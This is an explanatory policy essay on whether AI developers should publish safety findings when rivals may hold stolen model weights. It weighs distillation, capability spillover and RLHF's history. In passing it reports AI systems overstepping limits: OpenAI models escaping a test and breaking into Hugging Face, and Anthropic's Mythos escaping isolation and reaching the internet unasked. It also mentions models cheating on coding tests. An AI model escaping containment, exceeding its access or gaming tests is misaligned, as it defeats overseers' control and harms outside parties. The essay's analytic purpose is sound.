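# Sharing AI safety methods with rivals who may hold a developer's stolen model weights

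## What a rival gets when it steals a model, and what it does not

AI developers publish some of what they learn about making their models safe, including training methods, accounts of how their models misbehave, and measures against dangerous use. Deciding how much to publish is harder when a developer suspects that a rival is running a stolen copy of one of its models. The developer probably understands that model better than the rival does, and its advice might prevent an accident or an attack that would hurt both of them. The same advice might also make the rival's other models more powerful (capabilities spillover), encourage the rival to take larger risks with a technology that now looks safer (risk compensation), or show the rival how to get past protections on which the developer still relies. These benefits and risks depend largely on what the rival obtained.

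### What the file contains

A large language model produces text by running its input through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The weights are the learned numbers used in those operations. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, a notice from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes them as numbers that dictate how a model behaves and responds. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the output is useful.

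Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to smuggle out (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said that whoever steals the file gets the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and can then modify the model.

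The thief still needs computers. A model that size will not fit on one chip, and serving it to many users takes many more, which are scarce in China. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a shortage like his makes a finished model more tempting to steal but also limits how widely the thief can use it.

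A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything that training put into them. That includes the model's abilities, such as writing code or finding holes in other people's software, and also its refusals. A developer teaches a model to refuse a request for help with a nerve agent by training it further, which changes the same weights that hold everything else. A stolen copy will therefore refuse the request too, at least until the thief trains the refusal away. The copy also keeps the model's faults, so a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests will still cheat after it is stolen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on 20 November, made a similar point about the Chinese models that American companies download. Someone can adapt and rename such a model and build it into other products, and each of them still carries "the original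 model's training and behavior".

A model's weights do not include the protections that the developer runs around it. When a customer uses a commercial model over the internet, the request goes through the developer's service, where separate programs can inspect the request and the answer and block either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes other protections that run there, including classifiers (programs that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary), tools that spot many accounts acting together, and identity checks on the types of account that people most often abuse. A thief who runs the model in its own data centre faces no filter or account monitoring, and the developer cannot ban the thief, update the copy or switch it off.

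The rival also does not get the training data, the recipe (the steps the developer used to turn that data into a model), or the developer's internal records. Those records include test results, incident reports, and notes on which faults the staff fixed and which they only learned to work around.

A thief may also get a version that was never released, because developers keep unfinished or deliberately unrestricted models for their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that OpenAI was running the models without their usual guardrails. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that one of the three, an unreleased model, was misaligned and had missed some of the usual training. A thief who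 copied a model like that would have one that behaves worse than the public product, and could find little published about it.

### Running a model without its maker's notes

A thief can therefore end up with a powerful model while knowing less about its faults than its maker does. The maker has tested the model at several stages, compared it with earlier versions and seen how it behaves with large numbers of users. A capable laboratory that stole the model file could run its own tests, but it would be rediscovering what the maker already knew, and tests miss some faults. The House committees, worried about American buyers, found that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A Chinese laboratory with a stolen American model would be in much the same position as those buyers, but would have no supplier to ask.

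How much a thief knows about the model's faults depends on what else it took. Toner recounts a 2023 break-in in which an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. She notes that such secrets often come down to a few sentences, perhaps one, in a document or chat. Notes on a model's failures can be just as short. An intruder skilled enough to steal several terabytes of closely guarded data may well have read the staff's messages first. But written notes never hold everything that the people who ran the tests know. It is reasonable, but not safe, to assume that the thief doesn't know the model's faults. If it already knows about a fault, publishing that fault gives it less new information.

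### Known thefts and alleged copying

Few cases of stolen model weights are publicly known, Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters story. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights and for an account of their defences. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered Alper's requests for comment. In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had asked nine companies similar questions, including whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they would tell the government about a threat (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

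The thefts Toner lists are of material related to model weights rather than the weights themselves. Besides the OpenAI messages, they include the large amounts of confidential material that Linwei Ding took while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. A court convicted him in January 2026. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

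In 2026 American officials and companies mostly alleged distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is ordinary, and Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. The complaint is that Chinese companies covertly distilled their competitors' models. In February Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop its own Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two models launched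 so close together. Moonshot had not replied publicly, and the Chinese government has rejected similar accusations before.

The broadest accusation came in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason for their progress, and Transformer's writers pointed out in July that nobody knew how much of Kimi's ability came from it. Toner's caution fits the public evidence better, because counts of accounts and exchanges show how hard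 the companies tried but not how much their models gained. The accusers also have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

The difference between theft and distillation matters when deciding what to publish, because a warning about a fault in Claude applies exactly to a stolen copy but may not apply to a model trained on Claude's answers. Distillation gives a rival a separate model with some of Claude's abilities and, Anthropic expects, few of its safeguards.

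Few cases of stolen weights are known, but one reason to plan for them is that theft may be harder to detect than distillation. A distiller has to keep coming back to the developer's service. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the agencies told companies to look for, such as accounts that are busy around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its distillation campaign was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. A thief may copy the weights only once, leaving the original in place, and can then run the copy where the developer will never see it.

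Even when a company notices a theft, the public may not learn of it quickly. Toner's source for the 2023 break-in at OpenAI is a newspaper story from 2024. She also cites a 2024 analysis by RAND, a research institute, which found many security improvements that the companies could make at once and a need for long-term investment to defend against more sophisticated attackers. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a hearing in April that the United States is "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to take them, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

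A developer that accepts this reasoning can adopt presumed theft, which means planning as if a rival already holds the weights even though nobody has detected a theft. There is some evidence against theft. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to question Claude through thousands of fake accounts, and MiniMax's rush towards the newer model suggests that it had no copy of that one. But this evidence covers only three companies in a particular period, and an intelligence service could hold the weights without sharing them with any of the three.

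### Three kinds of safety knowledge

A developer that presumes theft could publish several kinds of knowledge. An alignment technique is a training or design method meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend, such as training it to follow a written set of principles. A failure mode is a specific, known way that a model misbehaves. For example, Business Standard reports that a researcher testing Anthropic's Mythos model challenged an early version to escape an isolated system and send him a message. The model did so and then, unasked, worked out a way to reach the wider internet. A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting dangerous help. A thief gets the safeguards that are in the weights, such as refusals, but not those outside the model, such as filters and account checks.

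Safety knowledge can also be divided into model-specific findings and general methods. A model-specific finding, such as the Mythos incident, is about one model and holds for every unaltered copy of it, including a stolen one. A general method works on many models, whoever trained them, so a rival could use it on the stolen copy and on everything it builds itself. The division is not sharp, because two companies that train their models in similar ways may well produce similar faults, which makes a report on one model a possible hint about another. Developers publish many of their model-specific findings in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, failures and safeguards that usually come out with the model.

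Toner makes a related distinction in her testimony. She thinks companies could disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue and their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, with little harm to their competitiveness. She considers architectures, training recipes and full datasets more sensitive. Failure modes mostly belong in the first group. Alignment techniques are harder to place, because a method for training a model to behave well is also part of a training recipe.

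### Who might hold the copy

"Rival" covers holders with quite different reasons to care about any of this.

A state-backed developer works for a government or closely with one. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems that run on DeepSeek models. A military has strong reasons to want a model that does only what its operators tell it, since an agent that exceeds its instructions on a military network endangers its owner first. A state-backed developer with stolen weights therefore has a use for alignment techniques and warnings about failure modes, but much less use for safeguards that would block its own cyber operations. It may also define "safe" differently from the original developer. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive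 questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects.

A commercial competitor has a reason to fix faults that customers notice, because customers will not keep paying for a product that deletes their files or invents test results. It has less reason to fix faults that mostly harm strangers. Competition also pushes it to launch early, and in Transformer's judgment, the safety practices of Chinese companies are much worse than those of American ones. A competitor using a stolen model also has to hide the theft, so it can quietly apply a published fix but can hardly ask the developer how the fix works.

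A criminal group has the least interest in safety and wants the model to stop refusing requests. It may care whether the model is reliable enough to finish a job without exposing the group, but it is unlikely to have the staff or computing power to retrain a large model by following a research paper. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October 2026 used a Chinese penetration-testing tool, which probes computer systems for weaknesses and ran on a DeepSeek model.

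Criminals may not need to steal a model themselves if another holder distributes it. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 that way within two weeks of unveiling it. If a competitor renamed a stolen model, altered it slightly and released its weights, any criminal group with enough hardware could download and run it.

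## How publishing a safety finding could lower the danger from a stolen copy

A developer cannot fix a rival's stolen copy of its model, but it can publish what it knows about the model's faults and hope that the rival fixes them. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this case to explain why a country might share a technology in which it leads. Both sides stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) extends this reasoning to AI, on the grounds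 that the United States may want safer competitors for the sake of its own safety. RAND would still rather keep technical matters out of such cooperation, because many safety methods can also make a model more capable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for sharing safety techniques in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which treats openness about safety separately from openness about algorithms. He worried that publishing algorithms and code would bring competitors closer together, leaving the leader no time to pause. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a leader who is less than six months ahead may skip the work or be overtaken by someone less careful. Sharing safety techniques, on the other hand, "seems unambiguously good, at least if it does not spill over too much" into other kinds of openness.

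Theft produces the situation Bostrom feared, though he was not writing about theft. A rival that copies the leading model immediately catches up without having done the safety work, and neither side then has much time to spare. Publishing a safety method makes the rival more likely to use one, because adopting it takes less time than inventing it. Bostrom also pointed out that AI systems built from one template might all share the same control flaw. A stolen copy is the extreme case, since it starts out identical to the original.

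*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post about competition between states, argues that a country loses no strategic advantage by publishing alignment methods, because its adversaries become safer while it keeps its lead in capability. The post concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability, and suggests leaving out the sensitive details where possible. Theft undermines the part of the argument about keeping a lead, because the publisher no longer has one in the stolen model. But the post also argues that everyone is better off if nobody loses control of an AI system, and this matters more when both sides are running the same one.

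### What has to happen after publication

Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes looks for a way around a security setting that blocks a task. It publishes the finding along with a training method that mostly fixes the problem. The report prevents a disaster only if the rival is running the stolen copy, somebody there reads the report, the rival did not already know about the fault, its staff can apply the fix, its managers decide to, and the fix prevents harm that would have reached the developer or people it cares about.

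Outsiders can hardly tell whether a rival is running the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. A rival's likely motives offer some guidance on how it would use a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to one, because it would lack the chips and the scale to undercut the original developer. He sees more value in an unreleased model, which a lagging country could use to speed up its AI research. If he is right, the copy will mostly run inside the rival's organisation, where there are no customers to notice its faults and complain.

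The middle conditions in the chain come largely from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which studies the opposite problem of when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. Much depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession, and on whether they can absorb and apply it. Attackers gain little from a published finding if they could have discovered it themselves or can't understand it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the finding but not to discover it. An appendix suggests that the same framework could cover accidents, with careless users in place of attackers.

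Publishing a safety finding helps a rival fix its copy only if the rival can use the finding and would not have discovered it alone. A criminal group that can run the model but not retrain it probably could not use the finding, and a leading laboratory with its own safety researchers may not need many such findings. The likeliest beneficiary is an organisation whose engineers can retrain a model but have never studied how models go wrong, which might describe a military contractor or a mid-sized company. Who benefits also depends on what is published. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, code helps less capable readers most, while a strong scientific insight most helps capable readers who fell just short of finding it themselves.

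Publishing a software flaw often improves security because the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to all users over the internet. Nobody can send a patch to a stolen model, so the rival has to rebuild the fix from a published description. For some faults, a warning alone may be enough, because the rival can keep the model away from the systems on which it misbehaves.

The rival also has to want the fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, reputational and commercial pressures that push AI companies to deploy their models safely. Their main motive would therefore be self-protection. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun asked which safety work would still prevent serious harm after a theft. One commenter answered that thieves would want the safety methods too, since they also fear losing control, and that developers should publish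 them.

Many accidents with a stolen model would hurt only the thief, for example if the model deleted its operator's files. But an accident can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which was not running the test. As an example of a technique worth sharing, Bucknall and colleagues give one that reliably reduces the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. A system that did this would spread beyond the rival's country.

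### The chain as a formula

A short formula combines these conditions:

benefit = h × a × r × D

Here h is the chance that the rival runs the model. The chance of adoption, a, covers the four middle conditions: somebody reads the report, the finding is new to the rival, the staff can apply it and the managers choose to. The share of the risk that the finding removes once adopted is r, and D is the chance that the rival's use of the unrepaired model ends in a disaster that reaches the publisher. The benefit is therefore a reduction in the chance of disaster. To decide whether to publish, the developer compares this reduction with the drawbacks of publishing, expressed as a rise in the chance of an equally bad disaster.

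Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose D is 2%, a is 30% and r is 25%. If the rival is certainly running the model, publishing lowers the chance of disaster by 0.30 × 0.25 × 2%, or 0.15 percentage points. Suppose the harms of publishing are equivalent to a 0.05-point rise in that chance. Publishing is then worthwhile if h, the chance that the rival is running the model, is above 0.05/0.15, or one third. With these numbers, a developer that puts h at one in five should not publish, while one that puts it above one half should.

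The answer is very sensitive to adoption. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the break-even point moves like this:

| Chance of adoption (a) | Risk removed if the rival certainly runs the model | Chance of this (h) at which publishing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 points | 20% |
| 30% | 0.15 points | 33% |
| 20% | 0.10 points | 50% |
| 10% | 0.05 points | 100% |

At 10% adoption, a developer that is certain its rival runs the model only breaks even, and any doubt makes publishing a loss.

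A rival may be unlikely to adopt a published fix even when each step towards adoption looks likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rival reads the report, a 60% chance that a rival that reads it doesn't already know about the fault, an 80% chance that its staff can then apply the fix, and a 70% chance that its managers let them. The chance of adoption is the product of these, about 30%. If the rival has probably found the fault already, so that the 60% drops to 20%, the chance of adoption falls to about 10%.

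The formula can also overstate the benefit of publishing, because the rivals that adopt safety advice are probably the careful ones, whose use of the model was already less dangerous. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful rival adopts the cure 50% of the time and has a 1% chance of disaster without it. A careless rival adopts it 10% of the time and has a 3% chance of disaster without it. Average adoption is still 30% and the average chance of disaster is still 2%, but the benefit at certainty falls from 0.15 points to 0.10, and the break-even chance rises from a third to a half.

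Publishing a safety finding also helps the developer's own customers, who run the same model and benefit from the warning whether or not anyone has stolen it. The developer should subtract that benefit from the downsides of publishing before making the comparison.

### What presuming theft changes

Presuming theft means setting h close to 1. Security staff like to err on the safe side this way because a company that wrongly assumes a break-in only wastes some money on locks. Publishing a finding because of the same mistake can increase the danger. With the invented figures above, a developer that estimates h at 20% but plans as though it were 100% expects publication to remove 0.15 points of risk. On average it will remove 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 points that publishing adds whether or not the weights were stolen. Presuming theft is a good way to identify and prepare the findings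 that would matter to a thief, but the decision to publish them still needs an honest estimate of h.

That estimate should also be lower than the chance that somebody has stolen the weights, because a rival might have them but too few chips to run them at scale. This is plausible given the chip shortage that Liang Wenfeng described to DeepSeek's investors.

Theft matters most for findings about a specific model. A report that the model works around security settings is nearly useless to a rival without the model but valuable to one with a copy.

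Theft also reduces the harm from publishing such a finding. Developers have reason to keep quiet about a fault that attackers could exploit in the version on sale. But a thief can already experiment on its copy for as long as it likes, without the risk of losing an account, so silence protects the developer less against that thief. Silence still offers some protection against others, such as criminals and governments without a copy, who would read the same report. The reduction in harm may matter less than the change in benefit. In the worked example, if theft cut the harm from 0.05 to 0.03 points, the break-even chance would fall only from 33% to 29%.

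General methods help a rival whether or not it stole anything. Suppose the rival's own models carry a 1% chance of disaster, and it runs any stolen model alongside them. With the same a and r as before, a general method removes 0.075 points of risk even if there was no theft, which exceeds the 0.05-point downside of publishing. But general methods probably have a larger downside, since they are the most likely to improve the rival's other products. If the downside were 0.10 points, publishing would be worthwhile only if h were above one in six.

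A developer that is confident nobody took its weights might reasonably publish a general method and say little about the faults specific to its model. If it later suspected a theft, the case for describing those faults would strengthen much more than the case for publishing the method.

### Could the thief find the faults itself?

A thief with the weights can test the model continuously, examine its inner workings and retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, say that stealing the weights effectively puts the thief in the designers' position, able to use alignment techniques to adapt the model to the thief's own ends. RAND sees some truth in the view that China's researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American ones do. If that is right, a rival will often already know a finding when it is published, and in the worked example this was enough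 to eliminate the benefit of publishing.

Warnings about rare faults, or faults that appear only on long tasks, help a thief far more than warnings about faults that any tester would meet in the first week. Bostrom observed that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because abilities give them more objective feedback. A thief will see within a day that the model writes good code, but may take months to notice a fault that appears once in many thousands of sessions, and might notice it only when it does damage. The original developer has a much better chance of having seen the fault because it has many users.

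RAND's answer to the point about Chinese researchers is that a technical lead of even a few months could be important. RAND was referring to the advantage of keeping secrets, but a few months could also matter for hazards. If a rival would have found a fault on its own after six months, publishing the finding keeps the rival from running the model with that fault for those six months.

A developer might also stay silent because it expects another company to publish a similar warning soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the equivalent excuse for publishing harmful research, that somebody else would have published it anyway. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer waited for another to publish the warning, the thief would never receive it.

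### Would a more reliable copy serve a hostile state better?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the most developed version of this objection. They consider a hypothetical future AI that can do practically all intellectual work much better than people can. Anyone trying to seize power with such a system would need it to carry out a long plan faithfully, without ignoring or reinterpreting instructions. Alignment techniques make systems follow instructions, so they lower the risk of an AI acting against everyone but raise the risk of a person using it against everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the developers of constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and think the same tradeoff might exist in milder form for current models.

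This is a more serious problem for the formula than a thief who already knows the faults. Let m be the rise in the chance of deliberate harm when a rival adopts the finding. The benefit becomes h × a × (r × D − m). In the worked example, r × D is 0.5 points. If m is 0.25 points, publishing is worthwhile only when h is above two thirds. If m is 0.5 points or more, publishing is never worthwhile. Stronger evidence of theft doesn't change this, because the more likely the rival is to be running the copy, the more likely it is to misuse it.

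The value of m is often small because a stolen commercial model already follows instructions well, since its developer trained it to please paying customers, and because the thief can also use published techniques. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves report that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that safety training instils. A thief who wants an obedient model therefore needs little help from the developer's next paper, and m should count only what that paper adds.

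Findings also differ in how much they help a hostile operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some research could reduce the danger of losing control without making misuse more likely. One of their examples is robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions and does not directly change its goals. They also warn of a partial sort of alignment that makes misuse easier while hardly reducing the danger of losing control. A developer can apply their distinction to its own findings. For example, the report of Mythos escaping from an isolated system mostly prompts an operator to isolate the model better. A method that keeps an agent working faithfully through a week-long task, however, is very useful to a military planner.

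The objection is therefore strong against giving a hostile government new general methods for making models follow instructions, but much weaker against warnings about particular faults, especially those an operator can deal with by restricting what the model can access.

### Is a flawed copy an advantage to the developer?

Some people would rather leave the flaws in a stolen model unfixed. If the model writes faulty code, misreads intelligence reports or strays from its task, the rival wastes scarce chips. Its officers may also stop trusting the model, which would make its army a weaker opponent. Publishing a fix would improve the rival's model, and it would make theft more attractive because future thieves could expect fixes too.

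Withholding a safety finding works only while the damage stays with the thief. The forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) describes how a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, while one that keeps control of a very capable AI threatens its peers. Saying nothing about flaws in a rival's copy reduces the threat from an AI the rival controls, but increases the danger from the rival losing control. The developer also has no say in whether the rival uses the flawed copy for office paperwork or in an air-defence network. RAND's list of problems that may call for international cooperation includes geopolitical crises caused by failures of autonomous military systems.

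The advantage also lasts only while the fault hampers the rival and the rival hasn't found the cause. Once the rival finds it, it can fix the fault or work around it. If the rival never notices a problem, it has no reason to distrust the model and will use it as boldly as a sound one, so the developer faces the risk of an accident without gaining a weaker opponent.

The formula and the objection lead to the same conclusion about faults that merely make the model worse at its job. Bad code that only inconveniences the thief has almost no chance of causing a disaster for anyone else, so D is close to zero and the developer has no safety reason to publish the fix. The formula and the objection lead to different conclusions about faults that could send the model into other people's systems, and the case for leaving those faults in the stolen copy is weak. Silence would also leave the developer's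 own customers unaware of the same fault in the model they use, and a public warning to them would also reach the thief.

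## Whether safety methods also make a rival's models more capable

A developer that publishes a fix for a fault in its own model cannot stop a rival from trying it on other models, and the fix may make those models more capable as well as safer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop. This method also improved models' performance, and it now underlies most chat assistants. A developer therefore needs some idea of how much its safety methods improve capabilities and who benefits.

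### How a safety result becomes a capability

Some safety methods directly improve a model's performance. Training a model to give answers people prefer partly trains it to be correct, because people prefer correct answers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the standard arguments against alignment research, then tests how far it holds.

Other methods make a model dependable enough to use without adding to its skills. Suppose a model can do most of a bank's bookkeeping but invents one in every few hundred transactions. A method that stops this doesn't teach the model any bookkeeping, but the bank will now buy the model, and the money pays for more chips and staff. An army that has kept an erratic agent off its networks would likewise start using it once it became reliable. Bucknall and colleagues count this as a way for safety work to advance capabilities,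 since a result may make a system more suitable for deployment.

Testing methods can show a rival how to get more out of a model it already has. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to get the model to perform at its best, a process called elicitation. One early trick was to tell the model to "think step by step". According to Bucknall and colleagues, this greatly improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a score to aim for.

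Safety researchers also write software for running experiments, and much of it works just as well for other experiments. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues thought that sharing such software might add little because so much was already available. That was before Anthropic's researchers released agents that carry out the research themselves.

### Who gains, and what theft changes

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two capability risks of cooperating on safety. The work may advance the global frontier, meaning the best that anyone's models can do, and it may help a rival more than it helps the leader, narrowing the leader's advantage.

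Publishing a method that makes models more capable can advance the frontier or shrink the developer's lead, depending on whether the developer already uses it. Suppose the developer's best model scores 100 on a general test of ability, the rival's scores 80, and a new method adds 5 points to any model. If nobody has used the method yet, publishing it raises the scores to 105 and 85, which advances the frontier but keeps the lead at 20 points. If the developer has already used the method in secret, its 100 includes those 5 points, so publishing raises only the rival's score, to 85, and cuts the lead to 15. A developer worried about the speed of AI progress should therefore be most careful about publishing ideas that nobody has tried, while one worried about its lead should be most careful about publishing methods it already uses.

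Now suppose the rival has stolen the 100-point model. Publishing a method used to train that model does not improve the copy, because the weights already reflect the training. The developer has also lost most of the lead it was protecting, at least if the rival has the chips to run the copy, so helping the rival catch up does less harm. But the rival still doesn't know how the model was trained, and the published method would add 5 points to any successor it trains. This matters a great deal if the rival is a well-equipped national laboratory, but little if it can't afford to train a successor.

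The effect also depends on when the developer invented the method. The stolen copy was trained without any method invented after the theft, so publishing such a method could improve the copy as well as the successor. Publishing an older method is less risky but also does less for safety, since the copy's remaining faults are the ones that method failed to remove. It would help mainly by repairing damage the thief did when retraining the copy, and by making the rival's own models safer.

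The theft of a developer's weights doesn't reduce the harm of advancing the frontier. Companies that stole nothing read the same papers, so if a new safety method also makes their models more capable, publishing it to reach one thief speeds up the whole field.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Such a model knows a lot but is awkward to use. It may, for example, respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because text often continues that way. Developers usually begin by training it on good answers that people have written. Then the model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. In the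 usual version, the scores predict the choices like this:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then writes many new answers, more than human judges could read, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

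Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He gave his reasons for doing this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he wanted a working basic method first, so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it. Most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

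OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano's main critic in the comments under his post saw this as harm done by safety researchers. He argued that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that the product had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

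Christiano instead thought that ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. He believed that training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well. His evidence was a pair of OpenAI models from the time, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. In comparisons he had seen, the RLHF model was only modestly better. Another commenter pointed out that the two models might also have differed in their data, so the gap may not be due to RLHF alone.

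Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile to users in February 2023, is weak evidence on this question. The critic thought it had been trained with the next best thing to RLHF and was so bad that it had no commercial future. But this account of its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

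The two sides differed less in their numbers than in their accounts of what happened. Both could accept that $10 billion was about 2–5% of a year's investment in AI, if the total, broadly defined, was $200–500 billion. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen, partly because he thought the extra money went to companies aiming directly at general AI. Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days, but none of these figures is based on measurement.

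Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work on it achieved nothing, and if not, they are to blame for its effect on capabilities. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, here as in science generally, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is right, and it applies equally to a rival, because published work helps it make its models both safer and more useful sooner.

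The critic complained that RLHF had removed obstacles to selling AI, and Christiano accepted that it made models more useful, though he didn't think it increased the abilities most relevant to catastrophe. On either account, the gain came mainly from making existing abilities easier to use. A rival with a stolen commercial model already has that gain in its copy. The next method of this kind would mostly help the rival's own models, and only if awkward behaviour, rather than a shortage of chips or data, is holding them back.

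### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety tests measure anything separate from general ability. They worried about "safetywashing", in which a company makes its model bigger and advertises the higher score as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the single combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so they treated each model's score on it as its general capability. Then they ranked the models by general capability and by each safety test, and computed how closely each safety ranking matched the capability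 ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings and −100% exactly opposite ones.

Ability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a correlation near that level tells people little that an ability test wouldn't. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. They arranged every score so that higher meant safer, and a negative correlation therefore means that more capable models behave worse. These are some of the results for chat models:

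| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
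| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

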